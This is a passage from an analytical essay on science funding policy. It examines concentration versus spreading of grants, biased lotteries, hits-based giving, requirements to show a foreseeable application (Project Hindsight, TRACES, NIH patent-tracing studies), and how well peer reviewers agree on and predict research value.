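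This only works if scientists have a reasonable idea of each approach's chances and of how many others are pursuing it. Kitcher admitted that exact knowledge of the probabilities was an idealisation. He also found that prize-seekers could get stuck when a method needs many workers, because nobody wants to be the first to leave a crowded method for it when one person can achieve little alone. A laboratory head could solve this by moving a whole group at once, and a funder could do so by offering a grant large enough for a group. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself examined ways the priority rule could fail to direct scientists to the right problems.

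Competition for credit is less useful for dividing money between fields. A crystallographer can learn to build models much more easily than a particle physicist can become a botanist, and Kitcher mentions retraining as an obstacle to moving between fields. Scientists also need money to pursue a neglected idea, so the prospect of a prize won't sustain the alternatives if funders pay only for the favourite approach.

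### Five researchers out of 4,400

In *Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty*, Sorzano and Pueche-Granados (2026) reached a conclusion that seems to favour extreme concentration. They collected publication records for about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions over two consecutive five-year periods. For each period, they ranked researchers within their institution by number of papers, citations per paper, and citations to their most-cited paper, then averaged the three percentile ranks to give each researcher a score from 0 to 1.

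Researchers with high scores in the first period tended to have high scores in the second. The number of papers was the most stable measure, while citations varied much more. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados then tested rules that used the first period's scores to divide a budget, looking for the rule that maximised

U = Σ bᵢsᵢ,

where bᵢ is researcher i's share of the money and sᵢ is that person's score in the second period. The best version of a rule without a lottery set aside nothing for exploration and concentrated the money as much as the search allowed. The best version of a lottery funded just five researchers.

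Sorzano and Pueche-Granados attribute this to partial predictability and heavy-tailed returns. But heavy tails can't be the cause, because percentile ranks remove them. A researcher with ten times as many citations as the next person ranks only one place higher.

Giving all the money to the researcher with the highest expected score maximizes U because U is linear in money. Each extra euro given to a researcher adds the same amount, however much that person already has, so moving money to someone with a higher expected score always raises U. Suppose three researchers have expected scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. An equal split gives 0.8, and giving everything to the first gives 0.9. If returns were logarithmic, with the scores as weights, the best shares would be 37.5%, 33.3% and 29.2%.

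Heavy tails alone don't favour concentration. If 100 researchers each have a 1% chance of a discovery worth 100, the results will be extremely uneven. But nobody can tell in advance who will succeed, so a funder with a linear objective does equally well by supporting one researcher or all of them. The case for concentration is stronger if a funder can predict who will have the big successes, but Sorzano and Pueche-Granados found that these were only weakly predictable.

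The linear objective also extrapolates far beyond the data. If five researchers shared the whole budget equally, each would get about 880 times as much as under an equal split among all 4,400. The scores measure what people achieved with the funding they had, which is almost no evidence of what they could do with 880 times the average. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados cite a review by Aagaard and colleagues that found diminishing returns beyond a certain point, though extra money may bring steep gains before then. They still base the case for spreading money mostly on other goals, such as fairness and renewal, but diminishing returns would justify spreading it even if the funder cared only about impact.

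### The biased lottery

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados don't recommend funding only five people. They propose a *biased lottery*, in which everyone can win but researchers with higher scores have better odds. The funder chooses the probabilities pᵢ that maximise

(1 − α) Σ pᵢsᵢ − ατ KL(p‖u),

where sᵢ is now the score predicted from past work. The first part rewards giving good odds to high-scoring researchers. KL(p‖u), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the lottery departs from equal odds, and the funder sets α and τ to decide how heavily to penalise this. The solution makes each pᵢ proportional to

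exp((1 − α)sᵢ / ατ).

With α = 0.5 and τ = 0.2, a researcher who scores 0.9 is 7.4 times as likely to win a single draw as one who scores 0.5. Raising τ to 1 lowers the ratio to 1.5. In the full scheme, the funder draws a fixed number of winners, gives each a minimum grant, and uses the scores again to divide the rest of the money.

This is a transparent way to spread money, and a funder could try it without reading thousands of proposals. But the funder still has to decide how much to spread the money by choosing α and τ. When Sorzano and Pueche-Granados chose these settings by their linear measure of impact, the best α was zero, which removes the penalty. To justify its choice, a funder would need evidence on how quickly returns diminish or on what it learns from funding less established people. Several funders already use simpler lotteries, usually among proposals that have passed a quality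 check.

### Hits-based giving

Some private funders openly accept a high rate of failure. The best-known example is Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In a 2016 essay, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky called its approach *hits-based giving* and said it would consider work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. Coefficient Giving still aims to maximise expected value, with no inherent preference for low or high risk, according to its current page *Hits-Based Giving*.

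The argument for the approach is partly historical. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Karnofsky conceded in a footnote that these examples might suffer from survivorship bias, since nobody has counted the similar bets that failed. He thought the bias was less of a problem because few philanthropists had been prominent in each area.

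Karnofsky also argued against requiring strong evidence or expert consensus, because funders who require these tend to back ideas that others already support. He wanted a small number of well-informed people to make the decisions. The successes Coefficient Giving lists include its support, from 2017, for David Baker's use of machine learning in protein design, which helped Baker win a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. It also lists disappointments, such as research on gene drives against malaria, which has advanced the science but not yet saved lives.

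One objection to expecting most grants to fail is that a funder can then describe any failed grant as a reasonable bet. This objection is more serious when successes are expected to be rarer. If a funder makes 100 independent grants, each with a claimed 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is less than one in 30,000, so that result would be strong evidence that the estimates were wrong. If the claimed chance is 1%, all 100 would fail 37% of the time, and the funder would learn little from it.

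Funders can partly answer the objection by making predictions they can check sooner. Coefficient Giving requires grantees to have clear goals, and its staff forecast how likely grants are to succeed. By 2022 they had made 2,850 predictions, of which Coefficient Giving had scored 743. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, was 0.217. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.250. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, except that staff were overconfident when they gave a probability of 90% or more.

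These scores are some evidence that the staff don't simply fund whatever excites them. But about half of the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more, so they mostly can't show whether the funder is good at finding the rare successes that are supposed to justify its other grants. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered $1,500 towards a study to count those successes. The count would be more convincing if the funder had recorded in advance which grants were long shots and what would qualify as a hit.

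Coefficient Giving is now somewhat more cautious than this aim suggests. It suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants when the numbers are uncertain. This reason would apply even to a funder that does not mind variance.

### Why spread if variance doesn't matter?

For a funder indifferent to variance, diminishing returns are the main reason to divide money between fields. It should fund both batteries and vaccines, for example, if the best projects in each are worth more than the tenth-best project in the other. It doesn't need to fund both to guarantee at least one success, because they serve different purposes and a success in one doesn't make the other less valuable. Within a field, the funder also has a reason to back rival approaches to the same problem, because one success may be enough.

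The chance to learn more about a field also justifies small grants to fields that don't currently look best, provided the funder will see useful results in time and act on them. A funder who divides the money equally and never changes the division gets no benefit from learning.

Uncertainty about the estimates makes the best division more even, but only when returns diminish. Suppose two fields have logarithmic returns and estimated weights of 6 and 2, so the first should get 75% of the money. If the funder distrusts the estimates and moves each three-quarters of the way towards their average of 4, the weights become 4.5 and 3.5, and the first field's share falls to 56%. With constant returns, the first field would get everything both before and after the adjustment.

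Some funders also divide their money because they can't compare the benefits on a single scale. Coefficient Giving splits its budget among several broad views of how to do good, an approach it calls worldview diversification. This may be sensible when the views disagree about values, but it provides no formula for how much each view should get.

How widely a funder should spread its money also depends on its size. In the earlier example with an established, a growing and a new field, a funder with 100 units should support all three, but a funder with 10 units should give everything to the growing field, because even the tenth unit does at least as much good there as the first unit would elsewhere. A small foundation can therefore concentrate on one neglected field and leave the rest to others, while a national agency like UKRI is large enough to use up the best opportunities in any single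 field.

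## What is lost when research must show a foreseeable application?

However widely a funder spreads its money, it usually has more applicants than grants. It can narrow the field with a *foreseeable-application requirement*, a rule that researchers must name a likely practical use for their work before the funder will pay for it. This resembles Weinberg's technological merit, but Weinberg weighed that against other kinds of merit, while a proposal that fails the requirement is rejected whatever its other merits. A funder that applies the rule loses discoveries whose uses nobody could have named in advance.

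### When the requirement pays

Suppose 1,000 scientists apply to a funder that can pay for 100 projects and picks them at random. If all 1,000 projects went ahead, 20 would eventually succeed. The applicants could have foreseen the use in 8 of those cases, but nobody could have in the other 12. The funder now requires proposals to show a foreseeable application, and 300 pass, including those 8.

| | No requirement | Requirement |
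|---|---|---|
| Proposals the funder draws from | 1,000 | 300 |
| Eventual successes among them | 20 | 8 |
| Expected benefit if every success is worth 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Expected benefit if unforeseeable successes are worth 3 | 4.4 | 2.7 |

Without the requirement, the funder supports a tenth of the proposals and can expect a tenth of the successes. The requirement leaves fewer proposals, so the funder can support a third of them and expect a third of the 8 successes among them. This produces more value if all successes are equally valuable, but much less if those with unforeseeable applications are worth three times as much as the others. The two policies do equally well when an unforeseeable success is worth about 1.56 times as much as a foreseeable one.

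The requirement increases the expected benefit only if the proposals that pass are worth more on average than all proposals. If the passing proposals make up a share q of all proposals and hold a share s of the total value, the requirement multiplies the expected benefit by s/q. Here q is 30%. If all successes are worth 1, s is 40% and the requirement increases the benefit, but if the unforeseeable ones are worth 3, s is only 18% and the requirement reduces it.

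The size of the budget matters too. A funder with money for 500 projects would find only 300 proposals that meet the requirement and could expect 8 successes from them, compared with 10 if there were no requirement.

When a few successes are worth far more than the rest, a funder that tries one round with the requirement and one without could easily prefer the wrong policy. Suppose one of the 12 unforeseeable successes is worth 100 and all other successes are worth 1. The expected benefit is then 11.9 without the requirement and 2.7 with it. But without the requirement, the funder has only a 10% chance of picking the project worth 100. The other 90% of the time, it gets about 1.9 on average, which is less than it would expect under the requirement.

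### Project Hindsight and TRACES

To estimate s, researchers have traced useful inventions back to the work behind them. The best-known attempt is *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). The US Department of Defense sent teams of scientists and engineers to study 20 weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment, from the Polaris missile to a night-vision scope. The teams looked for ideas that earlier equipment had not used and traced them back to 710 documented "events", each made up of the conception of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

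Sherwin, the official who had overseen the project, summarised the results in *Science* in 1967. A recognised defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the events, and undirected science had produced 0.3%, or about two.

How far these figures support requiring a foreseeable application depends on how strict the requirement is. According to the final report, only 61% of the events had a specific military system as their objective. Requiring research to serve some defence need would have excluded about one event in twenty, while requiring it to serve a particular system would have excluded about two in five.

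The project's director, Colonel Raymond Isenson, also found that naming a specific application was not enough to predict whether anybody would use the research. It seemed to matter more that scientists knew which engineers needed their results, and that engineers knew who was working on their problems. The science used in the most systems included information theory and the transistor. Most of that work was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew the engineers' problems well.

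Hindsight did not look far back, because its teams considered only contributions made after the Second World War and had about three months for each system. Basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to be used in a weapon, but some undirected research took 20 years or more. Sherwin accepted that the results did not cast doubt on the value of undirected science over 50 years or longer. Isenson likewise doubted that anyone could have invented the transistor without knowing wave mechanics.

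The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science* (1968), usually called TRACES, examined the history of five innovations: magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope, and matrix isolation, a technique for studying unstable molecules. The researchers classified the events behind them as non-mission research, mission-oriented research, or development. About 70% of the events were non-mission research, and all five innovations originated in it.

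Each agency found that the kind of research it funded was the important kind, but they had also studied different kinds of innovation. Most of the weapons Hindsight studied had a predecessor that did roughly the same job, and an improved missile will naturally owe more to recent engineering than the first electron microscope did.

### Tracing medical advances

Project Hindsight influenced politicians, partly because its critics could answer only with stories. *Ben Franklin and Open Heart Surgery*, by the medical researchers Comroe and Dripps, describes a study meant to provide better evidence. Comroe and Dripps asked physicians to choose the most important advances in heart and lung medicine since 1945, so that they could not pick examples themselves to suit their belief in basic research. They then worked backwards from each advance to identify what people had needed to know first.

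Open-heart surgery required 25 bodies of knowledge. One was how to stop blood from clotting, because a heart-lung machine is useless if the blood inside it clots. The surgeon John Gibbon began work on such a machine in 1934, the year that pure heparin, which prevents clotting, became available. Physiologists had discovered heparin while studying how blood clots, not while trying to build a machine.

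Comroe and Dripps selected 529 key articles and classified 62% of them as basic research. They defined basic research to include any study of mechanisms, even the mechanisms of a disease, so this figure is weaker support for undirected science than its frequent use suggests. It is more relevant that 41% of the articles had no clinical aim. An article counted as clinical if its authors showed even a passing interest in a human disorder, so the other 59% would probably have met a lenient requirement to show a foreseeable application.

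Grant, Green and Mason (2003), in *From Bedside to Bench*, tried to repeat Comroe and Dripps's study for the intensive care of newborn babies and gave up. They could not work out how Comroe and Dripps had chosen their key articles, and found no principled place to stop tracing advances back through earlier research. For example, the use of steroids before premature births became standard only after a statistician's method for combining trials had shown that it worked, so the history of newborn care also included the history of statistics.

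They switched to a more mechanical method. They started with recent papers on five advances, collected the most-cited papers in the reference lists, and repeated the step until they had four generations of papers. Between 2% and 21% of this research was basic. They warned against reading too much into the result.

| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 military systems | To 1945 | 0.3% undirected |
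| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | No fixed limit | About 70% non-mission |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 41% without a clinical aim |
| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | About 17 years | 2–21% basic |

The studies that looked back less than about 20 years found little undirected or basic research, while those with no fixed limit found a lot. Their definitions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the pattern suggests that requiring a foreseeable application would look successful for a couple of decades before the losses appeared.

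Delay also reduces what a discovery is worth today. At 3% interest, a benefit that arrives after 20 years has to be 1.38 times as large as one that arrives after nine to be worth as much now. If unforeseeable successes take those 11 extra years, the break-even point in the example rises from 1.56 to about 2.2.

These studies estimate the share of important results that came from research with no practical aim (s), but they provide little evidence about the share of all proposals that had no such aim (q). If 41% of key articles had no clinical aim, and all key articles were equally valuable, a clinical requirement would have helped only if more than 41% of all proposals had none. Comroe and Dripps did not count the research that led nowhere, so they could not make this comparison. Similarly, undirected science could have been a bargain for the military even if it produced only 0.3% of the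 events, provided it received only 0.1% of the money.

### Following grants forward

A better design starts with all the grants and follows them forward. Li, Azoulay and Sampat did this in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* for 365,380 NIH grants, almost all that the agency made from 1980 to 2007. They searched for patents that acknowledged a grant, and for private companies' patents that cited an article a grant had funded.

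Only 8.4% of the grants led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that a private patent later cited. Requiring applicants to develop the application themselves would therefore miss most of the practical benefit. The gap is even wider for successful drugs. *NIH funding for patents that contribute to market exclusivity of drugs* linked 145,441 NIH projects to 313 approved drugs or the molecules they act on, but only 120 of those projects to patents on the drugs.

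Li and colleagues then compared grants with and without an obvious medical purpose. Half of the grants mentioned a disease in their abstract. Private patents cited research from 35% of these, compared with 30% of the others. If the NIH had funded only disease-oriented grants, and the additional ones had done as well as those it did fund, the share of grants with research cited by a private patent would have risen by two or three percentage points. The two groups were eventually linked to similar numbers of patents on marketed drugs, although the grants that didn't mention a disease took longer. Research on patients did no better than other research.

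This is the most useful evidence on the requirement because it includes the grants that came to nothing. It suggests that within medicine, s/q is close to 1. But patent citations are an imperfect measure of influence, and counting patents treats a minor device and a major drug alike. The NIH also chose all of these grants, so even those that mentioned no disease had seemed worth funding to a health agency. The study can't show how medicine compares with fields that have no obvious use.

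A funder dividing money between fields could reasonably ask what each field is for without requiring an answer for every project. Biology has clear medical uses, even if nobody can say which study of yeast will lead to one.

*The Dual Frontier* (Jones and Ahmadpoor, 2017) extended this kind of tracing to science as a whole by measuring how many citations separate a paper from the nearest patent. The distance is one if a patent cites the paper directly, two if a patent cites a second paper that cites the first, and so on. Kellogg Insight reports that 80% of papers with at least one citation connect to a patent in this way.

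That does not mean that 80% of research is useful. Most of the links are indirect, and a long enough chain of citations will connect almost anything. A patent may cite a paper that mentions an old theorem in its introduction, even though no one needed the theorem.

Jones and Ahmadpoor also found that papers and patents near the boundary between science and invention had more impact in their own domains. Useful research and scientifically important research therefore overlap more than defenders of pure science sometimes imply. But researchers whose paper is cited by a patent may not have foreseen the invention, so the result is weak evidence of what a requirement to show a foreseeable application would have selected.

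### Where funders have imposed it

In 1969 Congress applied the requirement to military research. The Mansfield amendment, which covered the 1970 budget year, barred the Department of Defense from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". This wording was close to the strict version of the requirement, which would have excluded about two-fifths of Hindsight's events. A year later Congress relaxed it, so that the Secretary of Defense only had to consider the research potentially related to a military function or operation.

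The amendment's effect on discovery is hard to isolate, because growth in federal funding for universities had already slowed. According to the National Science Foundation's *1970 Annual Report* (1970), federal funding for universities and colleges rose by only 2% in the 1968–69 academic year, after growing by 24% a year between 1963 and 1967. Some of the affected research also received funding elsewhere. In 1972, for example, the NSF took over a group of materials laboratories from the military. If other funders step in, society loses little from one agency's requirement, but it loses much more if they all adopt the same rule.

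Civilian funders have mostly used a milder requirement, asking applicants to describe the impact they expect. The NSF has judged proposals partly on their "broader impacts" since 1997, though these can include training students. Britain's research councils asked for a plan called Pathways to Impact for about a decade, until UKRI dropped it in 2020.

Applicants can get around such rules by exaggerating. *Is the use of sentient animals in basic research justifiable?* quotes two biologists who admit contriving connections to human disease to improve a grant application or paper. They considered this fair because the parallels were real, if often indirect.

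Exaggeration weakens both the benefits and the costs of the requirement. Suppose half of the 700 applicants who would have failed invent a plausible use, including half of those with unforeseeable successes. Then 650 proposals pass, 14 of which would succeed if funded. The expected benefit is 2.2 if all successes are worth 1, and 4.0 if the unforeseeable ones are worth 3. Both are much closer to the results with no requirement. If everybody exaggerates, the results are the same as with no requirement, but applicants have spent time inventing uses.

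### What CRISPR can and can't show

Most arguments against the requirement rely on famous discoveries that seemed useless at first. The Good Science Project, an American group that campaigns to reform research funding, cites CRISPR, a set of repeated DNA sequences that is now the basis of a powerful gene-editing method. Francisco Mojica was studying these sequences in single-celled organisms in the 1990s. He applied to the Spanish government for money before anyone knew what they did, and then went without funding for many years.

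This story shows how the requirement could block a valuable discovery, but collecting more such stories would not show how much is lost because of it. In the example, 12 unforeseeable successes came from 700 proposals. If they had come from 70,000, the stories would be the same, but funding that kind of work would be a hundred times less productive.

Stories can also lead us to underestimate the loss. Mojica kept going without the grant, but if a scientist gives up and nobody else makes the discovery, we don't know what was lost.

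Many of the stories about this loss may instead illustrate problems with peer review. The Good Science Project mentions Katalin Karikó, who struggled to get NIH money for the work on mRNA that later contributed to Covid vaccines. It also mentions the team that learned to manufacture human insulin, whose early proposal reviewers dismissed as an academic exercise. Both projects had obvious medical uses, so a foreseeable-application requirement should have let them through. Reviewers may have been too cautious or wrong, and removing the requirement would not fix that.

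Comroe and Dripps thought that national science policy should not be based on "for instances", or anecdotes, although they agreed with the people who told them. The Good Science Project itself says there is almost no rigorous evidence comparing strategic funding with funding that is open to seemingly irrelevant work. It proposes a new agency, with at least $100 million a year, to fund research that others reject as irrelevant or unfashionable. Researchers could then compare the agency's grantees with similar scientists who had applied through the usual channels, though an answer might take several decades.

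### The case for directing research

Research with a definite goal has an impressive record. During the Second World War, the US Office of Scientific Research and Development supported work on radar, computers and the atomic bomb. More recently, Operation Warp Speed spent over $10 billion to develop and test several Covid vaccines at once.

Hindsight reports that the Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on science and technology in the main period of the study, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion in the same areas. If all this spending had been equally useful to the military, about 60% of the knowledge used in the weapons should have come from work that the department supported, but 95% did. Hindsight is one of the few studies to report both s and q, but it counts only military uses. The other funders had different aims, and their research may have produced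 nonmilitary benefits.

Directed research may also depend on earlier undirected work. Vannevar Bush, who ran the wartime research office, argued that its successes were possible "only because we had a large backlog of scientific data", as The New Atlantis (2020) recounts. If he was right, requiring a foreseeable application would eventually make directed research less productive too. The example treats every success as independent, so it leaves out this effect.

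The philosopher Douglas (2026), in *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model*, argues that funders should stop expecting one kind of project to serve every purpose. She rejects the idea that society should pay scientists to follow their curiosity and trust that applications will result. Instead, she distinguishes six kinds of research, which need separate funding and separate tests of success:

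- mission-directed research, which a government agency steers toward a practical goal
- engaged public research, where patients or local residents help to set the goal
- private-interest research, which companies should mostly pay for
- regulatory research, such as trials of new drugs
- large infrastructure, such as telescopes and particle colliders
- curiosity-based research

For mission-directed work, Douglas would require more than a foreseeable application. The agency would keep checking that the research served the mission, and end it if it did not. In her example of an ecological project on military bases, the Department of Defense stopped funding one line of research when it no longer helped to manage the land, even though it was still scientifically interesting.

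For curiosity-based research, she would drop the requirement completely. Scientists would no longer need to make tenuous promises about future benefits. The funder would screen out proposals that lack basic competence and choose among the rest by lottery. She thinks society should pay for such work because people value knowledge and because discoveries change our understanding of the world in unpredictable ways.

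Separate streams would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate. They would also make funders more accountable, because the public could judge a mission by whether it achieved its goal. Taxpayers may reasonably care about this accountability even if it does not raise the average value of research.

But Douglas's evidence for directed research has the same weakness as the stories about CRISPR. She credits military funding with the jet engine, GPS and the internet but doesn't count the military projects that failed. Civilian missions can fail too. In 2012 the US government promised to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025. According to the Good Science Project, it has spent billions of dollars since then and is nowhere near either goal.

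Douglas also gives no rule for how much money each stream should get. Suppose the funder in the example gives 50 grants to proposals with a foreseeable use and 50 to those without. Its expected benefit is 2.2 if all successes are worth 1, and 3.9 if the unforeseeable ones are worth 3. This split protects a funder that doesn't know which is true, since it does reasonably well in both cases. But a funder that knew unforeseeable successes were worth 3 should give all 100 grants to proposals with no foreseeable use, for an expected benefit of 5.1.

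## How well do expert reviewers pick the research that proves valuable?

Most funders rely on expert reviewers to choose among proposals. Reviewers may disagree, in which case a scientist's chances depend on who reads the proposal, or they may agree and be wrong. Researchers study agreement by giving the same proposal to several reviewers. They study *predictive validity*, meaning how well scores forecast later results, by comparing the scores with what the projects went on to produce.

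### How an NIH panel works

Most of the evidence on how well reviewers predict value comes from the NIH. In the years studied, NIH staff sent each application to one of about 200 panels, according to its topic. Usually three panel members read it closely and scored it independently, in recent years on a scale from 1 (best) to 9 (worst). The panel then set aside the worst-scoring applications, nearly half of the total. At the meeting, the reviewers presented each remaining application, the panel discussed it, and every member scored it in private.

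The NIH averaged these scores and converted the average into a percentile among the applications that the same panel had reviewed. An application at the 5th percentile had scored better than about 95% of them. Each institute then funded applications in order of percentile, with occasional exceptions, until its money ran out. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reports that the cut-off, known as the payline, was seldom worse than the 20th percentile and had fallen to about the 10th at some institutes.

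### Do reviewers agree?

In an experiment published in 2018 that imitated NIH grant review, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 applications, with about three scores per application. Two scores for the same application were no closer than two scores for different applications. Hamilton (2018) reports in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* that individual reviewers were consistent with themselves but differed from one another in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score.

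Discussion brought reviewers on the same panel closer to agreement, but different panels still reached different conclusions. Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them.

However, the NIH had already funded all 25 applications in Pier's experiment, so they were probably all good. This matters because the usual measure of agreement depends on how much the proposals differ. The reliability of an average of n reviewers' scores is

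V / (V + E/n),

where V is the variance in the proposals' underlying quality and E is the variance of a single reviewer's errors. If the proposals are equally good, V is zero and so is reliability, however careful the reviewers are.

In *When zero may not be zero*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) examined 2,076 NIH applications of every quality. A single reviewer's score had a reliability of 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. When they kept only the top two-thirds of applications, the estimated reliability fell to zero. This somewhat exaggerates the drop, because they used the same scores to select the top applications and to measure reviewers' agreement.

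A rough calculation suggests how much of Pier's result could come from comparing similar proposals. If quality and errors follow bell curves, and the NIH funds the top 18% using scores with a reliability of 0.61, a single reviewer's reliability would drop from 0.34 among all proposals to about 0.21 among the winners. If the NIH had picked the best 18% perfectly, it would drop to about 0.10. Pier's estimate was zero, with a margin of error reaching up to 0.14. So the similarity of the proposals probably explains a good part of the disagreement, and the experiment does not show that NIH review is arbitrary.

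The largest recent study covers the full range of proposals and still finds low agreement. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and fixed their main methods before analysing the data. A single review had a reliability between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that a typical application received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

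The reliability of a score is also the weight a funder should put on it, and is the same quantity as α in Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimizer's curse. Suppose the average proposal scores 5 out of 7 and a single review has a reliability of 0.2. If one reviewer gives a proposal 7, the funder should expect a large group of reviewers to give it an average of about 5.4.

Funders often try to improve agreement by training reviewers or adjusting for harsh and lenient ones. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that removing every reviewer's general harshness or leniency would reduce disagreement by only 1.5%. Most disagreement depends on how a particular reviewer judges a particular proposal. Reviewers picked for their knowledge of the subject disagreed about 15% more than panel members did. These specialists may notice more of the issues on which informed people differ, or they may get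 the most difficult proposals.

Reviewers agree more often about bad proposals than good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, a study of biomedical applications, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

The gap was about the same for reviewers with more and less expertise, according to *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*.

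### Do good scores predict good results?

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of whether reviewers' scores predict a grant's results, covering 137,215 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same panel had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants and institution. Grants that scored about ten percentile points worse produced on average 7% fewer publications, 15% fewer citations, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%. The scores therefore contained information that a funder couldn't get from an applicant's CV.

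Fang and colleagues reanalysed the same data and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, since the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the scores explained only about 1% of the variance in results. If the NIH had used the scores to pick half of these grants, a grant in the top half by citations would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% in a random draw. Of the grants with a perfect percentile score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

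Both studies can be right because they address different questions. Li and Agha estimated how much average results differ between grants with better and worse scores, while Fang and colleagues asked how well a score predicts the result of an individual grant. Suppose reviewers sort grants into two equal groups, and each grant has a 12% chance of leading to a major discovery in the first group and an 8% chance in the second. Funding the first group produces 50% more major discoveries than funding the second. But the sorting explains only 0.4% of the variance in results, because most grants in both groups don't lead to a major discovery.

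In the reanalysis, each extra percentile point meant about 10 fewer citations on average, so a grant at the 15th percentile received about 96 fewer than one at the 5th. That difference is large compared with the average of 291 citations per grant in the full data. But the standard deviation was 574, so the scores poorly predict how many citations any one grant will receive. The difference in averages matters more to a funder that makes thousands of grants and cares about their total benefit.

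Part of the disagreement comes from the range of scores. Li and Agha included some grants with very poor scores, and it is easier to tell a good proposal from a weak one than from another good one. But the scores in their study were most informative at the very top. Fang and colleagues also found more citations for grants at the 2nd percentile or better. In *What does peer review know?*, Matt Clancy suggests that the results also differ because a few grants with enormous numbers of citations can dominate a comparison of absolute citation counts. He prefers Li and Agha's method, which uses proportional differences.

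Clancy still thinks review scores are a modest signal of a proposal's value. A proposal with the best possible score was about twice as likely as one at the 10th percentile to produce a one-in-a-thousand paper. If reviewers were really accurate, he would have expected it to be more like ten times as likely.

Getting reviewers to agree would not improve prediction much. If a single reviewer's reliability among funded proposals is 0.21, as in the rough calculation above, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.44. Removing all the remaining noise from the scores would raise the share of variance they explain from about 0.8% to 1.8%. The rest of the variance depends on the research itself, things no reviewer noticed, and the quirks of citation.

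Citations are a doubtful measure of value. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, quote an objection by Lindner and Nakamura that exaggerated or invalid results often attract more citations, and that scientists may cite a paper because it helps their argument. Reviewers who correctly gave poor scores to flashy but unreliable work could therefore look worse than they are. Citations could also make reviewers look better than they are. The people who review proposals in a field are often the ones who later cite the results, so if they share a mistaken view of what matters, their scores will predict citations without predicting value.

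### Do panels turn away good research?

Some evidence on reviewers' judgment comes from 2009, when Congress gave the NIH extra money and the NIH used $1.7 billion of it for projects it would not normally have funded. In a comparison by Park, Lee and Kim, which Clancy describes, ordinary grants produced 13% more publications than these extra grants. An ordinary grant had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the most-cited 5%, compared with 4% for an extra grant.

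The panels therefore ranked the projects in roughly the right order, but they would have rejected many good ones. The comparison also provides rare evidence of the marginal value of funding, since an extra grant was only about four-sevenths as likely as an ordinary one to produce a top paper.

Funders can also use their staff's judgement. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than the 50th percentile, and NIH staff had funded them as exceptions. These grants did better than their scores suggested. Staff may have recognised something that the panel missed, but they chose so few grants that the results are weak evidence of how well they would choose with a larger share of the budget.

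Gallo and Glisson reviewed 48 studies that tested reviewers' decisions against some outside measure, usually publications or citations. Of the studies that included unfunded applicants, 91% found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of the others. In these percentages, a study that found a tiny effect counts as much as one that found a large effect. Comparing funded and unfunded applicants also overstates reviewers' accuracy if the money itself helps the winners publish more. Some studies avoid this problem by using applicants' records from before the decision, but they then test whether reviewers can recognise past success.

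Overall, the review suggests that panels can tell poor proposals from good ones but struggle to tell good ones from excellent ones. Panels often fund unproductive work and often reject good applicants. Gallo and Glisson reanalysed 227 biomedical grants and found that a third had led to no publications, though these had scored only slightly worse than the others. They also cite an estimate by Bornmann and colleagues, based on applicants' later citation records, that puts the rate of wrongful rejection at 32–48%. Gallo and Glisson work for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs peer review for funders, so they have some interest in the result.

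### Do close experts predict better?

The NIH studies used whole panels' scores, so they could not show which reviewers predicted well. *Expert predictions and errors in research funding decisions* (Franzoni, Guerini and Stanaj, 2024) used individual reviewers' scores from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder of mostly medical research. The data covered 16,636 evaluations of 5,769 proposals submitted between 2012 and 2018.

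The researchers used a language model to measure how closely each proposal resembled the reviewer's own publications, and counted the closest quarter of evaluations as expert. An endocrinologist might be an expert on a proposal about pre-diabetes but not on one about brain disorders. Because the same people reviewed proposals both closer to and further from their own work, the researchers could adjust for some reviewers being better judges than others.

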